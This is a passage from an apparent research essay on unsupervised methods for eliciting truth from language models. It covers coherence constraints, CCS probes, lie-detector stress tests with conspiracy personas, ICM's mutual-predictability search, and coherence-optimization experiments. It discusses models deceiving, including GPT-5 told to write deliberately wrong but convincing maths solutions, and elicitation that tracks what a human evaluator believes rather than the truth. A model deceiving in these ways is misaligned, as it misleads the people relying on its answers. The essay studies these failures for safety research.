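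Many of these worlds are familiar kinds of falsehood, such as fiction. A carefully plotted novel about the harbour may contain no contradictions. It will leave many details open, such as how many steps the lighthouse has, but any consistent way of filling them in gives a complete labelling that passes every test. Hofweber and colleagues point out that imagining, like believing, represents things as being a certain way, but is not defective when it is false. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. Coherence cannot distinguish imagining from believing, because a person can imagine as coherently as they believe.

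A conspiracy theory can be just as consistent if its supporters relabel the evidence. Suppose they believe that the bridge is open and the council is hiding this. A photograph of the barrier would seem to refute them, but they can label "the photograph is genuine" 0 and "the council forged the photograph" 1. Each new piece of evidence adds statements to the set, but the larger set still has a consistent labelling.

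Another rival labelling is the settled opinions of a real person, which language models are good at expressing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. They tested whether eight probes from earlier work would flag the falsehoods or follow the persona's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. This kind of rival therefore already causes trouble in practice, but the study tested lie detectors in general, so it does not establish that a consistency search would return the persona's labelling.

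Some researchers accept the limitation openly. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) proposes checking sets of claims for contradictions, and describes this as a first step towards implementing a coherence theory of truth, on which a claim is true if it fits into a consistent whole. The paper suggests adding conclusively established facts as "boundary conditions", so that consistent sets of claims must also agree with observed reality.

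Kaarel Hänni, writing on the forum LessWrong for a team of six, draws the same comparison for CCS. Hänni proposes extending the search from negation to all the inference rules of a logic, and adds that a labelled example such as "2+2=4" would bring in a constraint from outside. Like any tautology, that example is true in every world, so labelling it would only remove the global flip and would not rule out any worlds. To do that, the labelled statement must be false in some of them.

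### Degrees of belief

Rounding probabilities to yes or no causes trouble with conjunction, so we might keep the probabilities and ask whether they are consistent with each other. Bruno de Finetti gave the standard answer in terms of bets. Suppose a person's probability for a statement is also the price at which they will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. By de Finetti's theorem, no combination of such trades guarantees this person a loss if and only if the probabilities are a weighted average of worlds. This means we can give each world a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the probability of every statement is the total weight of the worlds where it holds.

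Take someone with these probabilities:

- the bridge is closed: 0.7
- the ferry is running: 0.6
- the bridge is closed and the ferry is running: 0.2

Each number is reasonable by itself. But we can sell this person a ticket on the bridge for 70p and one on the ferry for 60p, and buy from them a ticket on both for 20p. They have paid £1.10 more than they received. If both atoms are true, they collect £2 on their two tickets and owe us £1 on ours. If only one is true, they collect £1 and owe nothing. If neither is true, they collect nothing. They never get back more than £1, so they lose at least 10p in every world.

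No weights could have produced those numbers. The worlds where the bridge is closed would weigh 0.7 and those where the ferry is running would weigh 0.6. The total weight is only 1, so the two groups must overlap by at least 0.3, and the overlap is the world where both hold. Raising the probability of the conjunction to 0.4 solves the problem, because the probabilities now match these weights:

| World | Weight |
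|---|---|
| Bridge closed, ferry running | 0.4 |
| Bridge closed, ferry not running | 0.3 |
| Bridge open, ferry running | 0.2 |
| Bridge open, ferry not running | 0.1 |

The same three trades now cost the person a net 90p. The person gains 10p in three of the worlds and loses 90p in the last. Weighted by the table, the average gain is 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 90p = 0. Any set of trades at these prices also has an average gain of zero, because its price is the weighted average of its payouts. The price therefore cannot be higher than the payout in every world.

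The other half of the theorem, that probabilities which are not an average of worlds always allow a sure loss, has a geometrical proof. Hess and Levine (2024) set it out with a weather example in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. The three probabilities are the coordinates of a point in space. The four worlds are the points (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and their weighted averages fill the tetrahedron with those corners. If a person's probabilities lie outside the tetrahedron, a plane separates them from it. An opponent can work out from the plane's equation how many of each ticket to trade.

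The theorem does not restrict the weights. Suppose the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, but someone gives a weight of 0.97 to the world where the bridge is open and the ferry is not running, and 0.01 to each of the other three. Their probabilities are then 0.02 that the bridge is closed, 0.02 that the ferry is running, and 0.01 that both are true. These probabilities are coherent even though they are badly wrong, and an opponent who knows nothing about the harbour cannot be sure of profiting from them.

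Moving from labels to probabilities therefore increases the number of assignments that satisfy the constraints, from the four corners of the tetrahedron to every point in it. One of these points is the share of residents who believe each statement. "What most residents believe" failed the conjunction rule, but the shares are 2/3 for the bridge, 2/3 for the ferry and 1/3 for both, which is an equal average of three worlds. Such shares obey all the laws of probability as long as every resident is consistent and has a view on every statement.

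Hänni noticed a similar problem in a search for a model's preferences. The standard axioms of rational choice constrain preferences between gambles, but ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity satisfies them. A feature that ranked gambles by expected rainfall would therefore satisfy the axioms as well as one that recorded the model's preferences.

### Measuring the distance from coherence

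De Finetti's theorem sorts probabilities into coherent and incoherent ones, but a search needs a score that can improve gradually. Hess and Levine measure how far a set of probabilities is from the nearest coherent set. If the given probabilities are q₁, …, qₙ, their incoherence is

L*(q) = the smallest value of ℓ(p₁, q₁) + … + ℓ(pₙ, qₙ) over all coherent p.

Here ℓ is a function that measures how much two probabilities differ, such as the square of their difference. L* is zero exactly when q is coherent. Hess and Levine also prove that the nearest coherent set for a given ℓ is unique if some coherent set is a finite distance away, so the measure also determines how to repair incoherent opinions.

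Measured by squared differences, the coherent probabilities closest to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 are about 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233. Each probability moves by 1/30, so the incoherence is 3 × (1/30)², or about 0.0033. We can compare the two sets in every world by adding up the squared differences between each set's probabilities and the true labels.

| Actual world | Error of the original | Error after repair |
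|---|---|---|
| Bridge closed, ferry running | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| Bridge closed, ferry not running | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Bridge open, ferry running | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Bridge open, ferry not running | 0.890 | 0.820 |

The repaired probabilities are more accurate in all four worlds. This is an instance of a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine use to motivate their measure. For a wide class of scoring rules and a matching choice of ℓ, the repair improves the score in every world by at least L*. So consistency brings opinions closer to the truth without anyone knowing what the truth is. But the guaranteed gain here is only 0.0033, while the remaining error is between 0.487 and 0.887, depending on the facts. Once the probabilities are coherent, L* is zero and the theorem guarantees no further gain.

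The measure also includes the consistency term of CCS as a special case. For a statement and its negation, the nearest coherent pair is found by subtracting half the excess q₁ + q₂ − 1 from each probability. If ℓ is twice the squared difference, L* then equals the CCS term, (q₁ + q₂ − 1)². If ℓ is instead based on expected surprise, the penalty for the same small excess is larger at extreme probabilities. By Hess and Levine's approximation, it is about five times as large when the probability is near 0.95 as when it is near 0.5.

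Hess and Levine propose using L* for many statements together. They would train a probe on each of several layers, give the probes several wordings of each statement, and include related statements such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". They would then compute a single L* over all the scores. They guess that a model's beliefs, if it has any, arise from a bundle of internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict, and that each probe captures one of them. A low L* would mean that the rules of thumb mostly agree. A high one might mean that the model has no belief on the subject, or only that the probes found the wrong things.

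The method would still need a term that rewards decisive answers, like the one in CCS, and the right choice is not obvious when there are more than two scores. One option that Hess and Levine discuss is to find the most spread-out weights that fit the repaired probabilities and penalise their entropy, which measures how spread out they are.

This extension would remove the rival labellings that made CCS so permissive. With enough combinations in the set, reversing only the label of the bridge adds incoherence, because that label no longer fits those of the compound statements. But the labelling that is true in any given world w has zero incoherence. If the set includes both atoms, the only weights that fit this labelling put everything on w, so its entropy is also zero. Every world therefore gets the same perfect score, and the objective cannot distinguish the actual one.

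### Whether richer constraints can isolate truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that coherence alone cannot identify truth. They had seen it fail when they trained CCS probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% is the lowest possible score. Most had learned which sentences contained a negation. On the model's last layer, the average score was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each kind were true. Levinstein and Herrmann had centred and rescaled the activations to prevent this, but it did not work.

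Their general argument does not depend on that failure. Let P be any property of a statement, such as being commonly believed. For every statement x,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

This holds because the second expression is the negation of the first. A probe could therefore track "x is true and commonly believed" instead of "x is true", and its two scores would still add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann also mention "x is believed by most people" as another property a probe could track. They concede that checking all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties, but say it "will not come close to isolating truth".

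The identity proves somewhat less than it seems to. Suppose the bridge is closed but hardly anyone knows. Then "the bridge is closed" is not commonly believed, and "the bridge is not closed" is not true. A probe that applied "true and commonly believed" to both sentences would give each a 0 and violate the negation constraint. To satisfy the constraint, the probe has to use the property for plain sentences and its opposite for negated ones. This is possible, since the LLaMA probes could evidently distinguish the two kinds of sentence, but the resulting feature is more contrived than "true and commonly believed" suggests.

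Checking conjunctions would also catch such a probe. Suppose everyone knows the ferry is running. The probe gives both "the ferry is running" and "the bridge is not closed" a 1, so it should give their conjunction a 1 too. But it gives the conjunction a 0, because the conjunction is false and therefore not "true and commonly believed". The negation detector has a similar weakness. It gives "the bridge is closed" a 1 but would give "the bridge is closed or the ferry is not running" a 0, because that sentence contains a "not".

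These cases support the best reply to Levinstein and Herrmann: they tested the weakest constraint available, and richer constraints rule out nearly every labelling. With two atoms, a labelling picked at random from those that respect negation has a 1 in 64 chance of also respecting conjunction. With three atoms, the chance is about 1 in 4 × 10³⁷. A feature would be unlikely to pass such a test by accident. Any feature that passed would have to describe a complete and possible state of affairs, and one might hope that a model contains few such features.

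The reply is right about accidental rivals, and Farquhar and colleagues also expect added constraints to exclude the most trivial ones. But they expect the simulated beliefs of other people to remain a problem, and these satisfy the added constraints for the same reason that the model's own beliefs do. Far fewer than 10³⁸ labellings would then remain, but they would still include the ones that a safety researcher most wants to exclude, such as the labelling that matches what a human evaluator would conclude.

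Even a strict coherence test might not favour the truth over a simulated tourist's opinions. Tourists contradict themselves, and an accurate simulation would reproduce the contradictions, whereas the true labelling has an L* of exactly zero. But a model's own opinions are unlikely to be perfectly coherent either, so the test would compare two small amounts of incoherence, and the model's might not be smaller. Any incoherent set of opinions also has a coherent set close to it. If the tourist's probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, a probe that reports 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233 gets a perfect score for coherence while following the tourist almost exactly.

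Richer constraints also require the probe to handle more kinds of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann trained other probes with correct labels on plain statements about several subjects, then tested them on negated scientific facts. The probes were 37% to 41% accurate, worse than guessing. Adding labelled negations from another subject and the plain versions of the test statements to the training data raised accuracy only to 53% to 60%. If a probe that is fairly accurate on plain statements fails on "not", it will probably do no better on "if" and "or", and a search that includes such statements would score it as incoherent. Hänni observes that "suppose p; then q", "p and q" and "p implies q" are also hard to distinguish in English, and suggests starting with a curated set of simple claims, such as that a famous building's height lies between two given numbers.

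Models are becoming more coherent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared how models behaved across 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of answers or decisions. For the most capable models, a single underlying state was enough to reconstruct the behaviour, with scores above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it more reasonable to say that such a model has an opinion. It also means that consistency checks will detect fewer errors, because a model that is mistaken about the harbour will increasingly be mistaken in the same way however it is asked.

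## Mutual predictability: why several concepts can tie

Logic alone permits one labelling for each possible world. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a 2025 method from Wen and colleagues, searches for labels that obey a few logical rules and that a language model can predict from one another. Mutual predictability excludes most of the labellings that logic permits, but labels that follow a popular mistake can be just as predictable as correct ones.

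### The score and the search

ICM works on a list of claims, each followed by "True" or "False". It relies on *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. To test a label, ICM puts all the other labelled claims into the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label in question. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

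predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is the text of claim i and yᵢ is its label. The highest possible value is zero, which occurs when the model can predict every label with certainty from the rest.

Predictability alone rewards some useless labellings. If every label in the prompt is "False", the model will readily predict another "False". ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for pairs of labels that break a logical rule:

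score = α × predictability − number of inconsistencies

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. At 50, the penalty for inconsistency is tiny. Their formula counts each inconsistent pair twice, once in each order, so each pair lowers the score by 2 points, the same as a 4% fall in the probability of a single label (with natural logarithms). This may be why they found that maximising the score still left many inconsistencies, and why the search also repairs them directly.

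No computer could try every labelling of thousands of claims, so ICM uses an approximate search inspired by simulated annealing, a technique that tolerates steps in the wrong direction early on and fewer of them later. It starts with about eight randomly labelled claims and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, usually an unlabelled one that shares a logical rule with claims already labelled.
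2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
3. If two labels now break a rule, try every permitted combination for that pair and adopt the best one if it raises the score.
4. Keep the changes if the score has risen. If it has fallen by d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T).

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and slowly declines. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth. It can also return to a claim it has already labelled, which lets it correct early mistakes. It needed two to four steps per claim on average.

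The search starts with a few random labels as a compromise between labelling no claims and labelling all of them. With no initial labels, the model lacked context about the task and performed close to chance. When Wen and colleagues labelled every claim at the start, either randomly or with the model's unaided guesses, the search often got stuck. The finished labels serve as examples in a prompt or as training data.

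### What the logical rules leave open

The rules are simple, though the published wording of some differs from what the researchers implemented. The true labelling with every label flipped and the labelling that marks everything False are both good tests of a rule.

In some datasets, the task is to judge which of two responses is better. These datasets contain both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and the stated rule is that the two claims cannot both be True. Labelling both False satisfies this rule. A worked example in the paper's appendix uses a stricter rule that excludes the all-False labelling by requiring the two labels to differ. If each pair has one True, flipping every label still satisfies both rules, because each pair still has one True. Each pair can also be flipped independently, so with m pairs, 2ᵐ labellings satisfy the stricter rule, as in CCS.

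GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, has several proposed solutions to each problem. Two solutions cannot both be True if their final answers differ. Labelling every solution False again satisfies this constraint, but swapping True and False in the correct labelling usually violates it. If the solutions to a problem give 12, 15 and 20, and 12 is correct, the swap labels both 15 and 20 True. The swap satisfies the constraint only if the incorrect solutions to each problem all have the same final answer.

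*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler relatives of ICM. Its version of the maths rule also requires solutions with the same final answer to get the same label. This addition changes neither result, but it could exclude the true labels. Wen and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps when they decided which solutions were correct, so two solutions that reach 12 could need different labels if one of them uses faulty reasoning.

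The third dataset, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, with several answers to each. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues of their method, states the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be correct. Read literally, the rule excludes the flip wherever a question has two different wrong answers, but also the truth wherever two correct answers are worded differently.

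According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the implementation instead used the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and different labels otherwise. This allows the flip again, since reversing every label preserves which ones match. It also leaks information about which answers are correct. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same correct label. If the model is sure that London is wrong, the rule makes it label the other three wrong too.

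| Rule | Global flip of the truth | Everything False |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, as stated: not both True | survives | survives |
| Comparisons, as implemented: exactly one True | survives | fails |
| GSM8K, as stated: different final answers not both True | fails if a problem has incorrect solutions with different final answers | survives |
| GSM8K, as implemented by Shrivastava and colleagues: also, same answer, same label | fails in the same cases | survives |
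| TruthfulQA, as stated: different answers not both True | fails if a question has two different wrong answers | survives |
| TruthfulQA, as implemented: labels match when the correct labels match | survives | fails if a question has both right and wrong answers |

When flipping every label still satisfies the consistency constraints, only mutual predictability can exclude the flipped labelling. The appendix of Wen and colleagues' paper gives four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. A labelling that favours lying and hacking would satisfy the consistency rule, but the model's understanding of the word "harmless" counts against it.

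### Reversed labels in the prompt

Predictability ignores a flip if the model treats a prompt with reversed labels as the mirror image of the original. In symbols, for every claim i,

P(opposite of yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labels reversed) = P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labels).

The two sums are then equal term by term. If the logical rules also permit the flip, the whole score ties.

A model that treated labels as arbitrary symbols would satisfy this condition, but "True" and "False" have meanings that the model has learned from a vast amount of text. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested how far examples in a prompt can override such meanings, giving eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with either correct or systematically reversed labels. With eight correct examples, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified film reviews as positive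 or negative with 92.5% accuracy. With reversed examples, it followed the reversed labels 52.6% of the time, whereas a model that treated the labels as arbitrary would have followed them 92.5% of the time.

Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts cannot override the meanings of labels in models of this size. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the paper's main measure counts answers that are both correct and in agreement with the reversed labels. No answer can be both, so the measure was guaranteed to be zero. The other results suggest that the reversed examples were still competing with the labels' usual meanings. One reversed example lowered accuracy on the film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

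A month earlier, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) had reported that even models of about a billion parameters learn reversed labels. The models saw up to 32 examples in which an incorrect option consistently replaced the correct one, and their answers were scored as right if they chose that incorrect option. Every model scored higher than it did without examples, and most kept improving as the number of examples grew. But a model without examples tends to give the correct answer, which was scored as wrong, so the gains start from a low base. The gains show that models move towards reversed labels, but not that models follow them as readily as normal ones.

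An experiment with ICM also suggests an asymmetry. Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with labels that were all wrong. If the model had treated these as a mirror image of the correct labels, the search should have labelled the remaining claims in reverse too and ended with very low accuracy, but accuracy fell only moderately. The logical rule implemented for TruthfulQA cannot explain the recovery because it allows reversed labels, so the model must have favoured the normal meanings of "True" and "False". However, there were few initial wrong labels, and a search that had already labelled hundreds of claims in reverse might not recover.

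### Three concepts with the same score

Labellings that follow different concepts can also tie, and we can calculate when for an idealised model. Suppose the model has three hypotheses about what determines the labels in a list of claims about the harbour town: common belief, correctness, or sentiment (whether the claim describes something pleasant). It gives these hypotheses initial probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and updates them by the laws of probability as it receives labels. Each hypothesis determines every label.

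| Claim | Common belief | Correctness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms have sunk ships near the harbour | True | True | False |
| The lighthouse is the oldest in the country | True | False | True |
| The water is clean enough to swim in | False | True | True |
| The harbour wall is about to collapse | False | False | False |

We can score a labelling by its joint probability, the probability that the model gives to all the labels together. For the correct labels, we can calculate this one label at a time. The first is True under common belief and correctness, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The second is False, which leaves only correctness, so its probability is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The model can now predict the last two with certainty. The product is 0.8 × 0.375 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, the initial probability of the correctness hypothesis.

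The labels that follow common belief have a joint probability of 0.5 by the same reasoning. The difference between the logarithms is

log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.74 bits

in favour of common belief. More claims do not change this. Once the model knows which concept the labels follow, each further label has a probability of 1 and leaves the product as it was. A thousand extra claims would neither help correctness catch up nor extend the lead of common belief.

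ICM instead predicts each label from all the others. If we hide the second label of the correct labelling, the labels for the other claims are True, True and False. The label for swimming rules out common belief, and the label for storms rules out sentiment. Correctness is the only concept left, so the model predicts the hidden label with certainty. The same is true whichever label we hide and whichever concept the labels follow.

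| Labelling | Initial probability | Joint log-probability (bits) | ICM's predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common belief | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | −1.74 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 0.2 | −2.32 | 0 |

All three labellings have the best possible predictability, so they tie exactly if they also satisfy the logical rules. For this tie, every pair of concepts must disagree on at least two claims, so that when ICM hides one label, another still distinguishes them. If common belief and correctness disagreed only about the lighthouse, hiding that label would leave both hypotheses open. The model would then give the popular label a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the correct one 0.375, and common belief would again lead by 0.74 bits. Adding a second claim that separates the truth from the popular mistake removes this lead and makes the two equally good by ICM's measure.

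The same calculation applies to reversed labels. Suppose the model also gives a probability of one in a million to a fourth hypothesis, that someone swapped "True" and "False". By joint probability, the correct labelling then beats its reversed version by about 18 bits. But once the other labels leave no alternative, the model predicts each reversed label with certainty, and predictability is zero again. The model need not start with equal probabilities for the two meanings, as long as the other labels can shift its predictions to the reversed meaning. This limits what we can learn about ICM from experiments with eight examples, since ICM may put a hundred or more labelled claims into a prompt.

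Real models are never certain, and their uncertainty can break the tie. Suppose that, once the concept is clear, the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 and each popular label 0.90. Each claim then adds log₂(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.08 bits in favour of correctness, on either measure, so about ten claims overcome the 0.74-bit lead in joint probability. If the two probabilities are swapped, each claim favours common belief by the same amount, and its advantage grows without limit as claims are added. This may be more realistic for hard questions, since a model can predict the popular answer well even when it cannot work out the correct one.

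### Coherence as joint probability

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of why methods like ICM work, based on the joint probability of a set of answers under a pretrained model. It calls the logarithm of this probability the answers' coherence. Like the calculation above, its formula predicts each answer from the ones before it, whereas ICM predicts each answer from all the others. Qiu and colleagues argue that debate between two copies of a model searches for coherent answers, and that ICM uses a close variant of this coherence measure.

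Their main illustration concerns sauces. Someone eats burgers with mayonnaise, mustard or something else, and French fries with mayonnaise, ketchup or something else. A model gives these probabilities to the combinations:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

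If the model answers each question separately, it doesn't choose mayonnaise for either. On burgers, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 and mustard has 0.35, and on fries, mayonnaise trails ketchup by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. ICM's measure also ranks mayonnaise on both higher. Each mayonnaise answer has a probability of 1 given the other, for a total of 0 bits, while mustard and ketchup each have a probability of 0.5 given the other, for a total of −2 bits.

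The example shows that searching over whole sets of answers can give a different result from answering one question at a time. It also shows a drawback that Qiu and colleagues do not point out. By the model's probabilities, answering "mayonnaise" twice gets 30% of answers right on average, while answering "mustard" and "ketchup" gets 35%. The most coherent set is the most likely to be entirely right, but another set can get more answers right on average.

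Qiu and colleagues expect coherence and ICM's measure to agree approximately when there are many questions. The model will then learn nearly as much from a few answers as from all of them, so it matters little whether it predicts each answer from only the earlier ones or from all the others. In the three-concept example, the two measures differ by only 1.00 to 2.32 bits, however long the list is. But those few bits are all that separates the concepts, so the measures can be nearly equal for every labelling even though one has a single winner and the other has a tie.

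According to the theory, an unsupervised method's search gets its information from the pretrained model, which has learned from text about the world. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the whole process semi-supervised, even though the search itself uses no labels. A different model would make different answers coherent. For example, they suggest that a model of what people find easy to understand could steer the search towards readable answers.

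Qiu and colleagues also use this to answer the objection that a search for coherence might settle on a conspiracy theory. They argue that most conspiracy theories conflict with what the model learned in pretraining and so have low joint probabilities. That seems right for theories few people believe, but pretraining offers less protection against a widely shared mistake, because the training text will contain it many times. They leave open whether pretraining narrows the possibilities to one.

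They do propose a condition under which the prior is truthful enough: the true answers must be more coherent than a set of answers drawn at random from the model is on average. In the three-concept example the true labels have a coherence of −1.74 and the average is −1.49, so the condition fails. But satisfying it would not be enough. With probabilities of 0.45 for common belief, 0.40 for correctness and 0.15 for sentiment, the true labels have a coherence of −1.32 and the average is −1.46. The truth now beats the average and still loses to common belief, at −1.15. (Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem that links coherence to short descriptions, but it concerns a guarantee for the worst case.)

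### Searching for coherent answers

Qiu and colleagues tested a search for coherence on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote out its own answers. Each run used 100 problems and lasted 40 rounds. In each round, the most successful version kept a random quarter of the current answers as examples and drew new answers to the other problems. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 problems not used in the search, it rose from about 30% to about 40%.

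The model improved without seeing a correct answer, but it may not have learned any new mathematics. Its developer, Meta, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with a different prompt, so the search may have recovered an ability that the model already had but did not show with the initial prompt.

The runs' best rounds averaged 45.9% accuracy and came around round 20. Identifying a run's best round requires the correct answers, and comparing later rounds with it exaggerates how much the run deteriorated. With 100 problems, chance can move a run's accuracy by up to about five points in either direction in a typical round, so the luckiest of 40 rounds could be ten points above the average without any real decline.

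The paper gives better evidence of over-optimisation elsewhere. In early trials, each round relied only on the previous round's answers. Some runs collapsed into a narrow set of answers, and results varied widely. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing an average of half the new answers from the model without the previous round's answers as examples. The text also sometimes became unnatural after many rounds, although it still scored well on automated tests.

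The most vivid case involved 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the science answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones. One reply about photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call the example lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results. The example still fits the theory well, because a single style makes all the answers easier to predict from each other, and the search found one that did not suit most of the questions.

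In a more encouraging experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and also deliberately wrong but convincing ones, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored both. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them individually. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable each group of about five related solutions became when the model scored them together, and this increase was larger for the honest solutions. They conclude that optimising for joint plausibility across many contexts amounts to being truthful. That conclusion is too strong, because in the three-concept example the labels that follow common belief are jointly plausible too. GPT-5 had also simply been told to deceive, and a consistent set of false solutions might be harder to detect.

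### ICM's results

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels. They also trained CCS probes and reported results from the best layer and the better of the two directions.

| Dataset | ICM | Training with other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
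| Alpaca (which response is more helpful and harmless) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

Of these impressive results, the one on TruthfulQA is the most relevant to ties, because its questions are meant to separate correctness from common belief. The leak in the consistency rule is a reason for caution, but results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse when Wen and colleagues removed the rule, so the leak cannot account for most of the success. The model's labels there evidently followed correctness rather than the misconceptions. Alpaca is less informative about truth. Its test labels are the majority opinion of four people, so a labelling that followed common opinion would be scored as correct.

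Removing the rule had a much larger effect on Alpaca, where the search then almost always gave every claim the same label. The rule as stated would have allowed every claim to be labeled False. Preventing that requires the stricter version, with exactly one True in each pair.

In another test, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and changed enough of them at random to match the accuracy of ICM's labels. ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes fit a concept that resembles correctness but differs from it in places, and they would be hard to detect by checking for internal consistency.

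ICM did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, defined that poem as the better one, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. They explain that a preference for the sun is not "salient" to the model, meaning that it has no connection to the model's idea of a good poem. Labels based on the sun could still have scored well, because a model that saw a hundred pairs labelled this way might well have noticed the pattern and predicted the rest. But the same is true of labels based on rhyme or length, so the objective did not favour the sun rule over these others.

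ICM also depends on what the model can already do. Wen and colleagues trained reward models, which score an assistant's responses, from Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 examples, human labels gave better results on average than labels from ICM. The difference was clearest on two hard test sets, where most of the reward models were close to chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

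### Simpler methods that do almost as well

Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success. To test this, Shrivastava and colleagues built simpler methods from parts of ICM, leaving out the predictability score. For each method, they measured how far it closed the gap between the model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones.

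A prompt with a couple of randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples must help by showing the model the kind of task and the answer format.

The best simple method combined logical consistency with bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% when the researchers trained the model instead of prompting it. Training on answers the model gave without examples, after correcting them for consistency, nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

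These results show that ICM's global score, which takes a lot of compute, is unnecessary on such datasets, since bootstrapping did well without any check on the labelling as a whole. Predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping also chooses each label in light of the others. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it may raise mutual predictability indirectly.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not compare the methods with ICM directly. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. When the task was to guess an author's gender, accuracy reached about 65% and fell back to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to locate it. Shrivastava and colleagues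 therefore relied on ICM's published figures. The prompts used for those figures had an extra space at the end, which may have lowered them.

ICM also needs more computation than bootstrapping. Every step recalculates the probability of every label found so far, so the work grows with the square of the number of claims. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four H200 processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

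When the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the accuracy of models trained on correct labels rose by roughly ten percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model new things, but that labels the model generated itself cannot. They did not test ICM on the larger training set.

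They also compared CCS with a probe based on mutual predictability, and the two performed about equally well. They attribute this to both methods looking for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin, which agrees with the earlier finding that the confidence term of CCS matters more than its negation constraint. All these comparisons used favourable datasets, with roughly balanced answers and no prevalent feature more salient than correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and no technique performed reliably well on them.

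## Which consistent labelling a method finds in practice

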